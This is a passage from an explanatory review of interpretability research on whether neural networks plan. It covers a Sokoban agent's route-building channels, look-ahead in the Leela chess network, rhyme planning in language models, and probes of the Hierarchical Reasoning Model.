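Other kernels then extend these fragments. Let R(x) be the activation for "push right" at square x in a row. In very simplified form, its next value is

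R′(x) ≈ g(a·R(x) + b·R(x − 1) + c·R(x + 1) + T(x) − D(x) − S(x)),

where a, b and c are positive weights and g keeps the result within limits. The term b·R(x − 1) extends a route forwards, since a box pushed right from one square may need another push right from the next. The term c·R(x + 1) extends a route backwards from a target. T(x) comes from neighbouring squares in other channels and lets the route turn a corner. D(x) comes from the other directions at the same square, which compete with "push right" until one of them dominates. S(x) stops the route at walls, targets and other boundaries. The real network spreads this computation over several layers and intermediate quantities, but these are the main parts that Taufeeque and colleagues identified.

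In one example, on a level of 20 × 20 squares, the plan starts as two chains, one growing forwards from the box and the other backwards from the target. The backward chain climbs a column in the "push down" channel, since a box would come down that column to reach the target. At a junction, it could keep climbing or turn into the "push right" channel. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so "push down" becomes stronger and suppresses "push right" at the junction.

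The chain then extends upward until it meets a wall, turns, and reaches a dead end at a second wall. The second wall makes the activation there strongly negative, and the kernels that extended the route now carry this negative value back along it. In the formula, a negative R at one square lowers the value at the next. The route weakens square by square until "push down" at the junction can no longer suppress the alternative. The chain then turns at the junction instead and eventually meets the chain coming from the box.

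To test this account, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the negative values near the dead end to positive ones. The wrong branch then persisted, and the network connected the two chains through the wall. The researchers also searched 512 levels for cases where part of a route lost more than half its strength in one step, just after a neighbouring square had turned negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. Because they selected cases that already looked like pruning, these figures don't measure what share of abandoned routes the mechanism explains. The lower figure may reflect other functions of negative values in short-term channels, such as selecting a direction.

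In a level with no dead end, where a box can reach its target by going down and then right or by going right and then down, both routes appear at the first tick. The route that starts with "down" is slightly stronger because of a small difference in the weights, and it suppresses the other route within two steps. When the researchers set the weights between the two channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

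### Removing memory, enlarging the board and retraining

If the path channels carry the plan from one move to the next, erasing their memory should hurt the agent's performance more than erasing the memory of other channels. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the contents of chosen channels with what the network would have computed from the previous observation alone, starting with an empty hidden state. This keeps recent information but removes anything the network had built up over earlier steps.

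| Channels that lose their memory | Number | Fall in solve rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6 |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5 |
| Random selection of path channels | 37 | 41.3 |

Erasing 59 channels would probably do more damage than erasing 37, whatever they contained, so the random selection makes the numbers equal. Even then, erasing path channels was about four times as harmful. The 10.5% is not negligible, though, and 21 of the other channels have no label.

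The description of the weights also made it possible to repair a failure on large boards. The trained network's output layers accept only boards of 10 × 10 squares, counting the outer walls, but its recurrent layers can process a board of any size. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues had replaced the output layers with a small probe that predicts the next action, which let the network play on larger boards. It solved the 20 × 20 level with the dead end but failed on 30 × 30 and 40 × 40 versions. In the 40 × 40 version, activity in the path channels faded as the route grew, and the plan could not extend beyond 10 to 15 squares.

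If the route fades because the kernels that extend it are too weak, strengthening them should help. According to the appendix of *Interpreting learned search*, multiplying the kernels that maintain and update the hidden state by 1.2 was enough to solve the 40 × 40 level. With a factor of 1.4, the plan got stuck in a loop and the activations elsewhere became chaotic. This is a good test of the explanation because the researchers used it to choose which weights to change and in which direction. Even with stronger kernels, routes still fade on much larger boards.

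The original network's solution might have been unusual, so Taufeeque and colleagues trained and examined four more networks from different random starting weights. An automatic method found 28 to 36 planning channels in each, including short-term and long-term ones. All four had kernels that extend routes forwards and backwards, and most also showed the clear pattern of competition between directions. The automatic method is less reliable than inspection by hand, with an F1 score of 73.7% for finding box and agent channels in the original network, so the exact counts matter less than the recurring structure.

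The weights between directions in the original network had already taken on this competitive pattern after 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their own network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training, and found that copies with more readable plans also gained more from extra thinking time. Both could improve simply because the agent gets better at the game, but the timing fits the idea that the extra time improves the readable routes.

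### Does the agent evaluate its plans?

There is now good evidence that the agent forms plans and that these plans guide its actions. Both a tiny probe and the channels themselves show connected routes. These routes get more accurate with time, and changing them changes what the agent does. It is harder to say whether the agent evaluates its plans by predicting their consequences.

Bush and colleagues describe several examples in which the agent appears to evaluate its plans. In one, the decoded plan first sends a box down a corridor to a nearby target, which would block the agent's way to another box and make the level unsolvable. Within a few ticks, a longer route replaces this one. In other examples, the plan sends two boxes to the same target until one of them gets a new destination.

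After the agent's first step, they also added a wall across its planned route. In all five examples they show, the decoded route changed to go around the wall. This test resembles the blocked-branch test on the corridor agent. When the researchers instead removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in only three of five examples. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop searching. An agent that kept comparing routes by length should have switched every time.

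Their best evidence on evaluation comes from a different set of levels. Each has a corridor with a box and a target at the far end, and another target at the entrance. A second box stands next to the entrance, with the agent beside it. One push would put this box on the nearby target and permanently block the corridor. The agent has to push it out of the way instead.

With corridors two squares long, the agent solved at least half the levels without extra thinking steps. It needed two extra steps to do as well with corridors of ten squares, and three with corridors of fourteen. A simple rule such as "don't block an entrance" should take no longer to apply when the corridor is longer. In the examples, the decoded path grows back from the far end of the corridor, and the plan for the nearby box changes when the path reaches the entrance. The far end of the corridor therefore seems to affect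 the first push, but only once the network has had time to connect the two.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. A probe they trained to find a value for each plan failed, and the thinking time a level required did not correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. In 2025, however, they argued that the strength of a route's activation works much like a value, since it falls when the route hits an obstacle and determines which route remains.

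Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two unfinished routes from a box to a target, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each with two squares left to complete. Both reached the target, but the longer one arrived with stronger activation and suppressed the shorter. When they left the longer route with three squares to complete and the shorter one with two, the shorter one won. So the network doesn't seem to compare route lengths. It normally finds short routes because they take fewer ticks to complete.

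This supports a more modest interpretation, in which the network has learned a path-finding heuristic that happens to suit Sokoban. Activation spreads along open squares, walls cancel it, and the first strong connection determines the route. The network considers each box separately, and no one has shown that it represents the whole board as it would look after a push. Much of Sokoban consists of finding routes for boxes, so a network using this heuristic could play well with little foresight about anything else.

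But a simple routine can still be planning. Breadth-first search, a textbook planning method, also spreads outwards from a starting point and takes the first route that reaches the goal. The pruning described above also lets a consequence count against a plan, because a wall at the far end of a branch weakens the choice at the junction that led there. That seems enough to meet the evaluation condition in a modest sense, at least for whether a box can get through. It is much less clear that the network evaluates plans for the whole level. The traced mechanism explains how a wall eliminates a route, but not how the network drops a route because it would cut the agent off from another box.

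Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. This claim depends heavily on treating the strength of an activation as the value of a plan. They acknowledge gaps in their account, including how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle can also change which plan it follows, in ways unrelated to which plan is best.

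### Other networks and another game

The DRC's design probably makes plans easier to find, because its layers keep a separate set of numbers for each square. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in two other versions, one with one layer and nine ticks per move and the other with nine layers and one tick. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found that their main results also held for a DRC with one layer and one tick.

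Both groups also studied a *ResNet*, a feedforward network, which must work out any plan from scratch at each move. Bush and colleagues report evidence that their ResNet plans in Sokoban. Taufeeque and colleagues found a plan in their ResNet that influenced its actions, but their other main findings did not hold for it.

There is much less evidence from outside Sokoban. Bush and colleagues probed a DRC agent that plays Mini PacMan, in which the player collects food in a maze while ghosts chase it. They call the results preliminary and say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. The analysis of the weights covers only DRC agents playing Sokoban, and Taufeeque and colleagues caution that a transformer, for example, might learn a different algorithm.

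## Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally picks its moves with a tree search guided by a neural network. The network outputs a policy and an estimate of who will win. Like the Sokoban agent, it keeps separate numbers for each square of the board, but it is much larger. It plays well even without the search. A bot on the chess website Lichess that used only the policy of a slightly smaller Leela network achieved ratings above 2600, far better than most amateurs. The studies below mostly examine the policy with the search switched off, so any look-ahead they find must happen within one pass through the network. "Leela" here means the network alone.

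### One token per square

Leela is a transformer with 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14. It keeps a list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, which are its tokens, just as a language model does for each token of text. Each layer has 24 *attention heads*, which move information between squares. For every pair of squares, a head computes a weight that determines how much information moves from one to the other.

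In its last step, Leela scores each move using only the numbers at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. For a rook move from d4 to h4, it uses the numbers at d4 and h4. Jenner and colleagues guessed that earlier layers might also store future moves on the squares those moves involve. The network's design doesn't require this, but they used the guess to choose which squares to examine.

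*Chessformer* (2026) reports that having one token per square also makes it easier to interpret a related network, Maia-3. Some of Maia-3's features were hard to understand from the positions that activated them most, but became clear once the researchers saw which squares were active.

Leela learned to predict the results of tree searches guided by an earlier network. This training could have taught it either to plan or to use shortcuts that give similar results.

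### Patching a single position

In one of the positions that Jenner and colleagues use, White's only winning move is knight to g6. Black has to capture the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. The rook move is the third move, counting each player's turn as one.

For activation patching, the researchers first make a "corrupted" copy of the position, with a small change on h6 that makes the knight move bad. They run Leela on both versions and save the activations from the corrupted one. They then run Leela on the original position again, but replace the activations at one square in one layer with those from the corrupted run. If the knight move becomes much less likely, that square must have held information the network needed. They repeat this for every square and layer.

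To corrupt a position, the researchers generate a few hundred small changes, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece. They keep those that reduce Leela's probability for the right move to below 10% but barely affect a much weaker network. An obviously important change would affect both networks, so the changes they keep should matter for subtler reasons.

In the early layers, patching has the largest effect at h6, where the two boards differ. In the middle layers h4 becomes important, and in the late layers g6 does. The effects at h6 and g6 are expected, because h6 holds the change and g6 determines the score of the knight move. But patching h4 makes Leela less likely to move its knight to g6, even though no piece would land on h4 until two moves later.

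The same pattern appears across the dataset. The researchers measure the effect in log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 reduces the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. The largest effect among the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the corrupted square and the first move's target, averages 0.55, enough to lower a 50% probability to about 37%.

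### From later moves to earlier ones

Information on h4 can only affect the knight move if it reaches the squares that determine that move's score. Jenner and colleagues patched each attention head in turn and found that one in layer 12, L12H12, had a much larger average effect than any other. This head often carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's, which in the example means from h4 to g6.

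To test this connection, they set its weight to zero and left the head's other 4,095 weights unchanged. In over 10% of puzzles, this reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. That is a striking effect for one of about 1.5 million attention weights, though the connection mattered less in most puzzles. Removing the other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

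Another experiment comes closer to testing evaluation. Leela has many attention heads that each follow the moves of one type of piece, including 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the network computes what a rook on h4 would do, it might use the rook heads to find which squares the rook would attack. Jenner and colleagues therefore blocked information leaving the third move's target square through the heads for the piece that would land there. They left the link to the piece's starting square intact, so the network could still represent the move.

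In 60% of the puzzles in this test, the log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking heads for other pieces, or blocking information from a random square, had little effect. This is the best evidence in the study that a future move's consequences affect the present choice. But the same heads probably also serve simpler functions, such as tracking which squares are under attack, so blocking them may remove more than a prediction.

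The researchers also trained a probe to find the third move's target square. Given the first move's target t, it scores every square y by

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t) + c,

where h_y and h_t are the activations at the two squares, and U, V and c are learned. The highest-scoring square is the prediction. The probe reached 92% accuracy after layer 12, while the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of Leela reached 15%. Training must therefore have made the move easier to read, although the probe might still be combining simpler learned features, such as which squares would allow a check.

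### What the choice of puzzles does to the conclusion

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept 22,500. They removed puzzles in which the weaker network gave any of the player's correct moves a probability above 10%, and puzzles in which Leela gave any of them less than 50%. They also kept only puzzles in which the weaker network gave the opponent's best reply at least 50%, so that the reply would be fairly obvious.

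Selecting hard puzzles is a reasonable way to find out whether Leela can look ahead at all, but the results don't show how often it does so in ordinary games, and the researchers don't claim that they do. Selecting puzzles that Leela solves also helps, because Leela would play the correct third move if it reached that position. The probe's labels therefore describe the network's own future choices as well as the best ones.

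However, these puzzles can't show how Leela deals with alternatives, because each has one good line and the opponent's reply is easy to guess. Much of planning in chess is working out what happens if the opponent plays something else, and these positions hardly require it. This may explain why patching the second move's target square had no comparable effect of its own, although Jenner and colleagues are unsure of the reason. They say they tested look-ahead along a single line, not whether Leela compares several.

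The filter also favours sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones. The effects are generally weaker in the remaining 17%. For L12H12 the result reverses in those puzzles, since removing the other 4,095 weights does more damage than removing the one from the third move to the first. The average results therefore describe sacrifices better than chess tactics in general.

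### Longer lines and a second candidate

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. For example, "112" means that the first two moves land on the same square and the third lands on a different one, as in the knight sacrifice on g6.

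Sorting the puzzles shows that the mechanism is specialised. Patching L12H12 reduces the log odds by 0.73 on average in group 112, the largest effect of any head in any group of three-move puzzles. When all three squares differ, or when the second and third moves share a square, no single head has a large effect. L12H12 also has a larger effect in lines that end in checkmate, while L12H17, another head in the same layer, has a larger effect in other lines.

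Patching the fifth move's target square has some effect in most groups. The effect is strongest when the opponent's fourth move captures on the square where the player's third move landed, and weakest when the fifth move recaptures on the fourth move's target square. The same ranking holds for the third move, which suggests that Leela uses a similar mechanism for moves at different distances ahead.

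Cruz used a separate set of 2,200 puzzles to study the seventh move. Patching that move's target square had a small effect, and a probe did only slightly better on Leela than on an untrained network. Cruz concludes that Leela can process information up to seven moves ahead and that this is near its limit, but the evidence is much stronger for the fifth move than for the seventh.

Probes can find the target squares of the opponent's moves with high accuracy, but patching those squares has no clear effect unless one of the player's own moves lands there too. In puzzles where all five moves have different target squares, the fourth move, which is the opponent's, is also harder to decode than the fifth. If Leela stepped through the game one move at a time, it would need the fourth move before it could work out the fifth. Leela may represent the opponent's moves in some other form, but these findings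 are a reason to call what it does look-ahead rather than mental simulation.

To study alternatives, Cruz searched about four million puzzles for positions in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. Each move had to lead to a fairly predictable reply and third move, and the first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares. Only 609 puzzles met these conditions, and the four groups for which Cruz shows results contain 36 to 111 puzzles each.

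With the two lines labeled A and B, patching the target square of B's first move consistently made Leela more likely to choose A, and patching the target square of A's first move made it more likely to choose B. Patching the target square of B's third move often made A more likely too. Cruz takes this as evidence that Leela considers both lines and their longer-term consequences.

That seems right, but it doesn't show that the two lines interact inside the network. Leela turns its scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so lowering one move's score raises the probabilities of the others. Suppose A and B are the only two moves and have equal scores, so each has a probability of 50%. Lowering B's score by 1 raises A's probability to 73%, even if the network computed A's score without considering B. Reporting the two scores separately would show whether patching B also changed A's score.

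Cruz's other results suggest that the lines stay mostly separate. L12H12 carries information from each line's third move to its own first move, with little exchange between lines. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) report that the pathways for different moves also ran largely in parallel in BT4, a newer Leela network. They approximated the network's layers with simpler features and traced which features contributed to each candidate move. The important information gradually gathered on each move's starting and target squares.

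The agent at the fork in the maze could compare the corridors by valuing each one separately and then taking the better one. Leela's output does the equivalent when it ranks the moves. For this to count as comparing lines of play, both scores must depend on predicted consequences, and the effect of the third-move squares suggests that they often do. This is modest evidence that Leela compares two lines, in positions chosen because it was undecided, but not that it searches many lines and drops the bad ones. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't settle whether Leela is planning or using sophisticated pattern matching.

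### Finding the right move and playing another

Sandmann and colleagues studied what happens when Leela gets a puzzle wrong. Using their version of the logit lens, they read which move each intermediate layer would choose. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer ranks the correct move first but the final output doesn't. They call these *forgotten puzzles*. With filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that Leela solved.

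The early layers tend to favour captures, and the middle layers tend to favour checks. Most of the correct moves in forgotten puzzles are captures, checks or both, so an intermediate layer will sometimes pick the correct move by luck, without looking ahead. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles.

The network showed much the same signs of look-ahead as in solved puzzles. The third move's target square was again unusually important in the middle and late layers. A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Removing the single L12H12 weight from the third move to the first reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. In one checkmate puzzle, it cut the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%.

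These results are mostly averages, so the network may have solved some of the 8,648 puzzles by lucky guesses. A more selective test used only puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the second-to-last layer still ranked the correct move first. After the one L12H12 weight was removed, the network no longer ranked the correct move first in 29.9% of these puzzles. In at least those cases, look-ahead helped keep the correct move first in the final output.

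In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, Leela still ranks the correct move first after the attention step of the final layer. The only step left in that layer is a feed-forward step, which processes each square separately. It can only reweigh information that has already reached each square, so it can't bring in a new refutation from elsewhere on the board.

The replacement moves suggest what drives the change. The correct line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, but Leela chooses a quiet move instead in 68.3%. To measure this preference, Sandmann and colleagues borrowed formulas from an older chess program, Stockfish 8, that score features such as the safety of a player's king. For a feature c and a layer that gives move m probability π(m), the preference is

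Δc = Σ π(m) · [c(position after m) − c(current position)].

A positive value means the layer tends to choose moves that increase the feature. The late layers shifted towards protecting Leela's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

The researchers then used positions from general play, rather than puzzles, to find the change in activations that would make Leela give less weight to the opponent's threats. Adding this change at layer 13, just before the final layer, recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same kind of change raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. Random changes of the same size had much less effect.

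Steering shows that a preference for safety can decide whether Leela plays the right move. It is less clear how much of the 71.7% came from recovering answers the network had already found. On the general set, steering also led Leela to solve 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it must do more than recover existing answers. Reducing the preference for safety will make Leela choose more sacrifices, and most forgotten puzzles need one. With steering, Leela solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed, but failed 129 it had previously solved.

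Lin and colleagues describe a similar case in BT4. White can give checkmate at once with the queen, but the network assigns that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. They trace the mistake to features that put too much weight on defensive concerns around White's g2 pawn. The example covers only one position, but it comes from a different network and method.

Leela fails to choose the correct moves in the forgotten puzzles, although its training target would have rewarded them. The network learned to match a search rather than to solve puzzles, so Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates its training targets on these puzzles. The search chose the correct move in 99.4% of them and gave it 93.1% of its visits on average. Leela's own estimate of who will win also favoured the position after the correct move over the position after the move Leela chose in 97.0% of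 cases.

The last layers still make Leela much stronger overall. When it plays from the output of layer 13, its rating in the researchers' tournament is 1,670, compared with 2,268 for the full network. Caution probably helps in most games, and the forgotten puzzles are positions where it leads to the wrong move.

A network can therefore contain a plan that is decodable and causally active but doesn't determine what the network does. In the checkmate puzzle, look-ahead made the right move several times more likely, but its probability was still only 5.8%, and Leela chose a bad move. The plan did influence the output, which is part of what the definition of planning requires, but something else had more influence. A researcher would have been wrong to predict Leela's move from the winning line in its activations, or to conclude from the bad move alone that Leela hadn't looked ahead.

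A probe trained on an agent's later behaviour can miss lines that the agent works out and then rejects. In the forgotten puzzles, the probe's labels came from the correct line, which Leela doesn't play. Using labels from both sources on the same positions would help to distinguish the plans a network forms from those it carries out.

### Moves on squares instead of whole boards

Wichers and colleagues tried a label-free decoder on an AlphaZero-style chess network, but it mostly produced the current board with pieces added or missing. The methods used on Leela probably succeeded because they had to decode much less. A move can be described by two squares, while a board decoder has to get all 64 right.

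In the knight sacrifice, at most five squares differ between the current board and the board at checkmate. A decoder that copied the current position would be right about at least 59 of the 64 squares but miss every change. Leela also has no obvious need to represent the whole later board. It could store on h4 that a rook landing there would be strong once the pawn has left its square, and pass that information to g6. Something similar happens in the Sokoban agent, which builds parts of a route backwards from a target without representing the finished level.

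The researchers also had more help. The puzzles came with the correct line, so they had labels for their probes and knew which squares to examine. Patching copies activations without translating them, so it doesn't require assuming that imagined states share a format with real ones. And they chose positions where look-ahead was likely to matter.

Relying on this help limits what the methods can find. They work best when a position has one or two clear lines and the researcher already knows them. A board decoder, if it worked, could reveal a line that nobody had thought to look for. The two groups also studied different networks, so the AlphaZero-style network may look ahead less than Leela does. Patching that network on similar puzzles would help show whether the decoder missed its look-ahead or there was little to find.

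## Planning probes in language and reasoning models

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token is a small action. The model plans in a modest sense if it represents a word it will write later and uses that word to choose the ones before it. The choice between "a" and "an" is about the smallest example. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write the article before the noun, and it can't choose the article reliably unless it already represents "accountant" in some form.

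Hanna and Ameisen divide planning into forward planning, in which representing a word causes the model to write that word later, and backward planning, in which the representation also shapes the words the model writes before that one. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of Austin at the word "Texas" might well cause the model to write "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" in any case, so this would only be forward planning.

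Researchers tested how Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters choose between "a" and "an". The smallest model always wrote "a", while the largest wrote "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it. The researchers then looked in each model for features that represented the upcoming noun. Setting these features to zero made successful models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying them by five corrected many failures. Multiplying random features did not help. The planned noun mattered little when the right article was "a", probably because a model can get those cases right by writing the more common article.

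The feature for "accountant" might just happen to raise the score of "an" directly. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen held the model's other features fixed, so that the planning features could act only on the output. This made the planning features' effect much weaker, which suggests that they act mainly through intermediate features that promote the article. In a similar task, models below 14 billion parameters could compute that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog". A model can evidently represent the coming word without using it to choose the verb. Even the successful cases involve looking ahead only two tokens, and they give no evidence that the model compares alternative nouns.

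### Rhyme planning in Claude

Writing a rhyming couplet requires looking further ahead, because the second line has to lead up to a final word that rhymes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes such couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

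Using much the same feature-tracing method as Hanna and Ameisen, the researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected the model to improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the end of that line. Suppressing both features and adding one for "green" changed the last word, but only when the researchers intervened at the line break.

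The planned word also affected the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model chose a transition that suited "habit" instead. When they added the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended the line with that word in 70% of cases.

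This meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, and two candidate words are active at once, which comes closer to considering alternatives than the "an accountant" example does. It is less clear that the model evaluates the candidates. None of the published lines ending in "green" rhymes with the line before it, which ends in "fall" in one case and "light" in another. If the model checked planned words against the rhyme, it might have rejected "green", just as the Sokoban agent usually replaced a poor plan once researchers stopped forcing it. But the added feature may have been too strong for such a check to override.

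Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, their method may have missed these features, or the model may not have planned. They say that the method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they present are cases where it succeeded.

### Readable at the line break, but rarely used there

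*Where's the Plan?* uses simpler tools to look for the same behaviour in the open model families Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. The researchers collected 1,200 couplets, removed the second lines, and had each model write its own. They trained linear probes on 1,000 of the couplets to predict the rhyme word the model would write, and tested the probes on the other 200.

Probes at the line break did much better than probes at the words that followed it, at least in the largest model of each family. As a negative control, the researchers trained similar probes to predict later tokens in ordinary text. These probes did no better at predicting eight tokens ahead than guessing from token frequency. The rhyme word also comes about eight tokens after the line break on average, so the couplet probes were detecting something that ordinary text lacks.

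What the probe detects at the line break may not be a plan. The first line's last word largely determines which words will rhyme, and the model may just copy information about that word to the line break. A probe could then predict "night" because it learned from the training couplets that "night" often follows "fright". The negative control can't rule this out, because ordinary text has no such clue. The researchers acknowledge that the line break may collect information about the rhyme that the model never uses later.

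They used activation patching to test whether a model uses its activations at one position to choose a rhyme. They ran the model on a line ending in "fright", replaced its activations at that position with those from a line ending in "fear", and checked whether the second line rhymed with "fear". The table gives the share of second lines that switched to the other rhyme when they replaced the activations in every layer at that position.

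| Model | Last word of first line (%) | Line break (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. When the researchers patched one layer at a time, changing the last word worked in early layers and stopped working around layer 30, where changing the line break began to work. The effect of changing the line break peaked at 63%. Five attention heads that carry information from the last word to the line break accounted for about 90% of that peak, while random sets of heads had no effect. These figures come from only five pairs of prompts, and the rate at the peak layer varied from 40% to 90% between pairs, but the contrast with the other models is too large to be an accident of sampling.

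The result for Gemma supports a weaker claim than the one for Claude. The test measures only whether the final rhyme changes, so Gemma may store only a sound at the line break and retrieve it near the end of the line. In Claude, Lindsey and colleagues found particular planned words and showed that these affected the words before them.

Hanna and Ameisen checked for this in Qwen3. In the larger models, features that mark the approaching end of the second line cause the model to attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme. This fits the patching result, in which Qwen3 kept relying on the first line's last word. The researchers could steer the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models to a new rhyme about 40% of the time, while the largest model rhymes correctly about 60% of the time without steering. They then took second lines written with and without steering, removed the last word,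 and had the steered model finish each one. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so steering had not changed the earlier words to set up the new rhyme. In a small minority of couplets, features for a specific word did appear just before a set phrase, such as "night" before "in the night".

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, also developed simpler tests that they could apply to many models. According to *Where's the Plan?*, Maar and colleagues found that most open models with up to 30 billion parameters rely on the last word rather than the line break. Llama-3.1-70B does the same, so size can't be the whole explanation. No one has yet explained why Gemma-3-27B differs.

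### Solution features that HRM may not use

The rhyme probes read information at a place where most models don't use it. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), the Sudoku and maze network whose intermediate grids look like a search, is a harder case because it clearly uses the hidden states that the probes read. In each cycle, it updates a low-level state several times and a high-level state once. It refines both over 16 steps.

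*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* trained linear probes on both states. The probes could read features of the puzzle, such as the walls of a maze, from the start, while features of the solution became more readable over the steps. At the last step, probes on the high-level state detected broken Sudoku rules with about 88% accuracy and whether a maze path connected start and goal with 94.5% accuracy. Both are yes-or-no questions, so these figures are less impressive if one answer is much more common than the other.

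The researchers then removed what the probes had found. If z is the state and ŵ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the new state is

z′ = z − (z · ŵ)ŵ.

After this direction is removed, a linear probe that relies on it can no longer tell the cases apart. Yet removing it did little harm, no more than removing a random direction. Interfering with the whole state was much more damaging. In Sudoku, freezing the high-level state near the start, so that it could no longer improve, lowered the share of correct cells by 9.1 percentage points, and setting the state to zero at every step lowered the share by 19.3 points.

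These results are compatible because a probe can read a fact that the network never uses, or uses in another form. Suppose the state stores the digits of a row, including two 3s, which break a rule. A probe may find a direction that indicates the violation even if the network never checks for violations. If the network does check, removing that direction leaves the digits in place, so the next update can find the conflict again. Setting the whole state to zero erases the digits too, while freezing the state keeps them but stops the network from correcting them.

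Damage from a whole-state intervention shows that the network needs something in the state, but not what it needs. Replacing the state with one from another puzzle is more informative. In Sudoku, replacing the high-level state this way pushed the output towards the other puzzle's given digits, so that state must contain information about the particular puzzle. In mazes, replacing the low-level state from the fourth step onward reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points, while replacing the high-level state had little effect until the end. The probes had decoded global features of the path from both states almost equally well, so their accuracy did not predict which replacement would have the larger effect.

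The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder, which represents each state as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. On Sudoku, removing the 50 most active features reduced accuracy by 3.63 points, and removing 50 random ones reduced it by 3.40. They conclude that the computation is spread across the state. But translating a state into features and back introduces errors, which could cause much of the damage in both cases. In an HRM trained by a different method, the two drops in accuracy were 29.64 and 29.63 points, so a shared cause seems likely. Running the state through the autoencoder without removing any features would show the size of this effect.

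A network would need to detect broken rules to evaluate a candidate solution. HRM's states contain information about broken rules, but the experiments don't show that HRM uses it to evaluate solutions. Steering experiments in Sokoban show that probe directions can strongly affect behavior in other networks, so each direction needs its own test.

### Which hidden steps a model skips

Liang and Pan studied a small model that reasons at six hidden "thought" positions instead of in text. During training, the same network also learns to write out each intermediate result. When it reasons silently, it learns to match the activations that written reasoning produces just before the answer. The model's task is to apply the multiply-and-add rule described earlier, keeping only the remainder after division by 50.

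With two applications of the rule, patching the thoughts worked only at the first two positions, although the intermediate result was readable at all six. Blocking the answer's access to all six, and to the markers around them, reduced accuracy to 3.8%. Restoring access to any one of the first four recovered most of the lost accuracy. The third and fourth positions therefore hold usable copies, even though patching either one alone repaired nothing. Perhaps the wrong copies at other positions outweighed the patched one. If so, a failed intervention at one position doesn't prove that the information there is useless.

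With three applications, both intermediate results were still readable. From four applications on, only the last one or two were readable, even with 31. The model sent the final input directly to the answer position and combined it there with the last intermediate result. The final input did not affect the answer through the thoughts.

Liang and Pan attribute the missing steps to the task, which lets a model forget much of the past. Multiplying by 10 and taking the remainder after division by 50 can give only 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40, so ten earlier results lead to each outcome. In general, a step merges d earlier results into one, where d is the greatest common divisor of the input and 50. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 merge results this way. A long calculation will usually have had such a step recently, so the model can often do well with the last few inputs and a rough summary of the distant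 past.

When the divisor is a prime such as 41, no step merges states, so every input continues to matter. In this case the model's accuracy fell sharply, and even the last intermediate result was no longer readable. This fits the explanation, though a model that fails to learn a task gives little evidence about how it would have solved it. A second task gives better support. Liang and Pan replaced the arithmetic with a fixed set of random functions, varied how many of them merged states, and found the same pattern. Giving the model up to 20 thought positions in the arithmetic task did not make it work through more steps.

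The model may not skip the earlier results entirely. Patching the thought positions partly repaired errors in early inputs, so some information about those inputs passes through the thoughts. The model may combine several steps into one, or store the early results in a form that neither the logit lens nor a linear probe can decode. In either case, the six thought positions do not correspond to six steps of mental simulation. They also do not form a plan, because the task offers no choice of action.

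### The final answer or the next word

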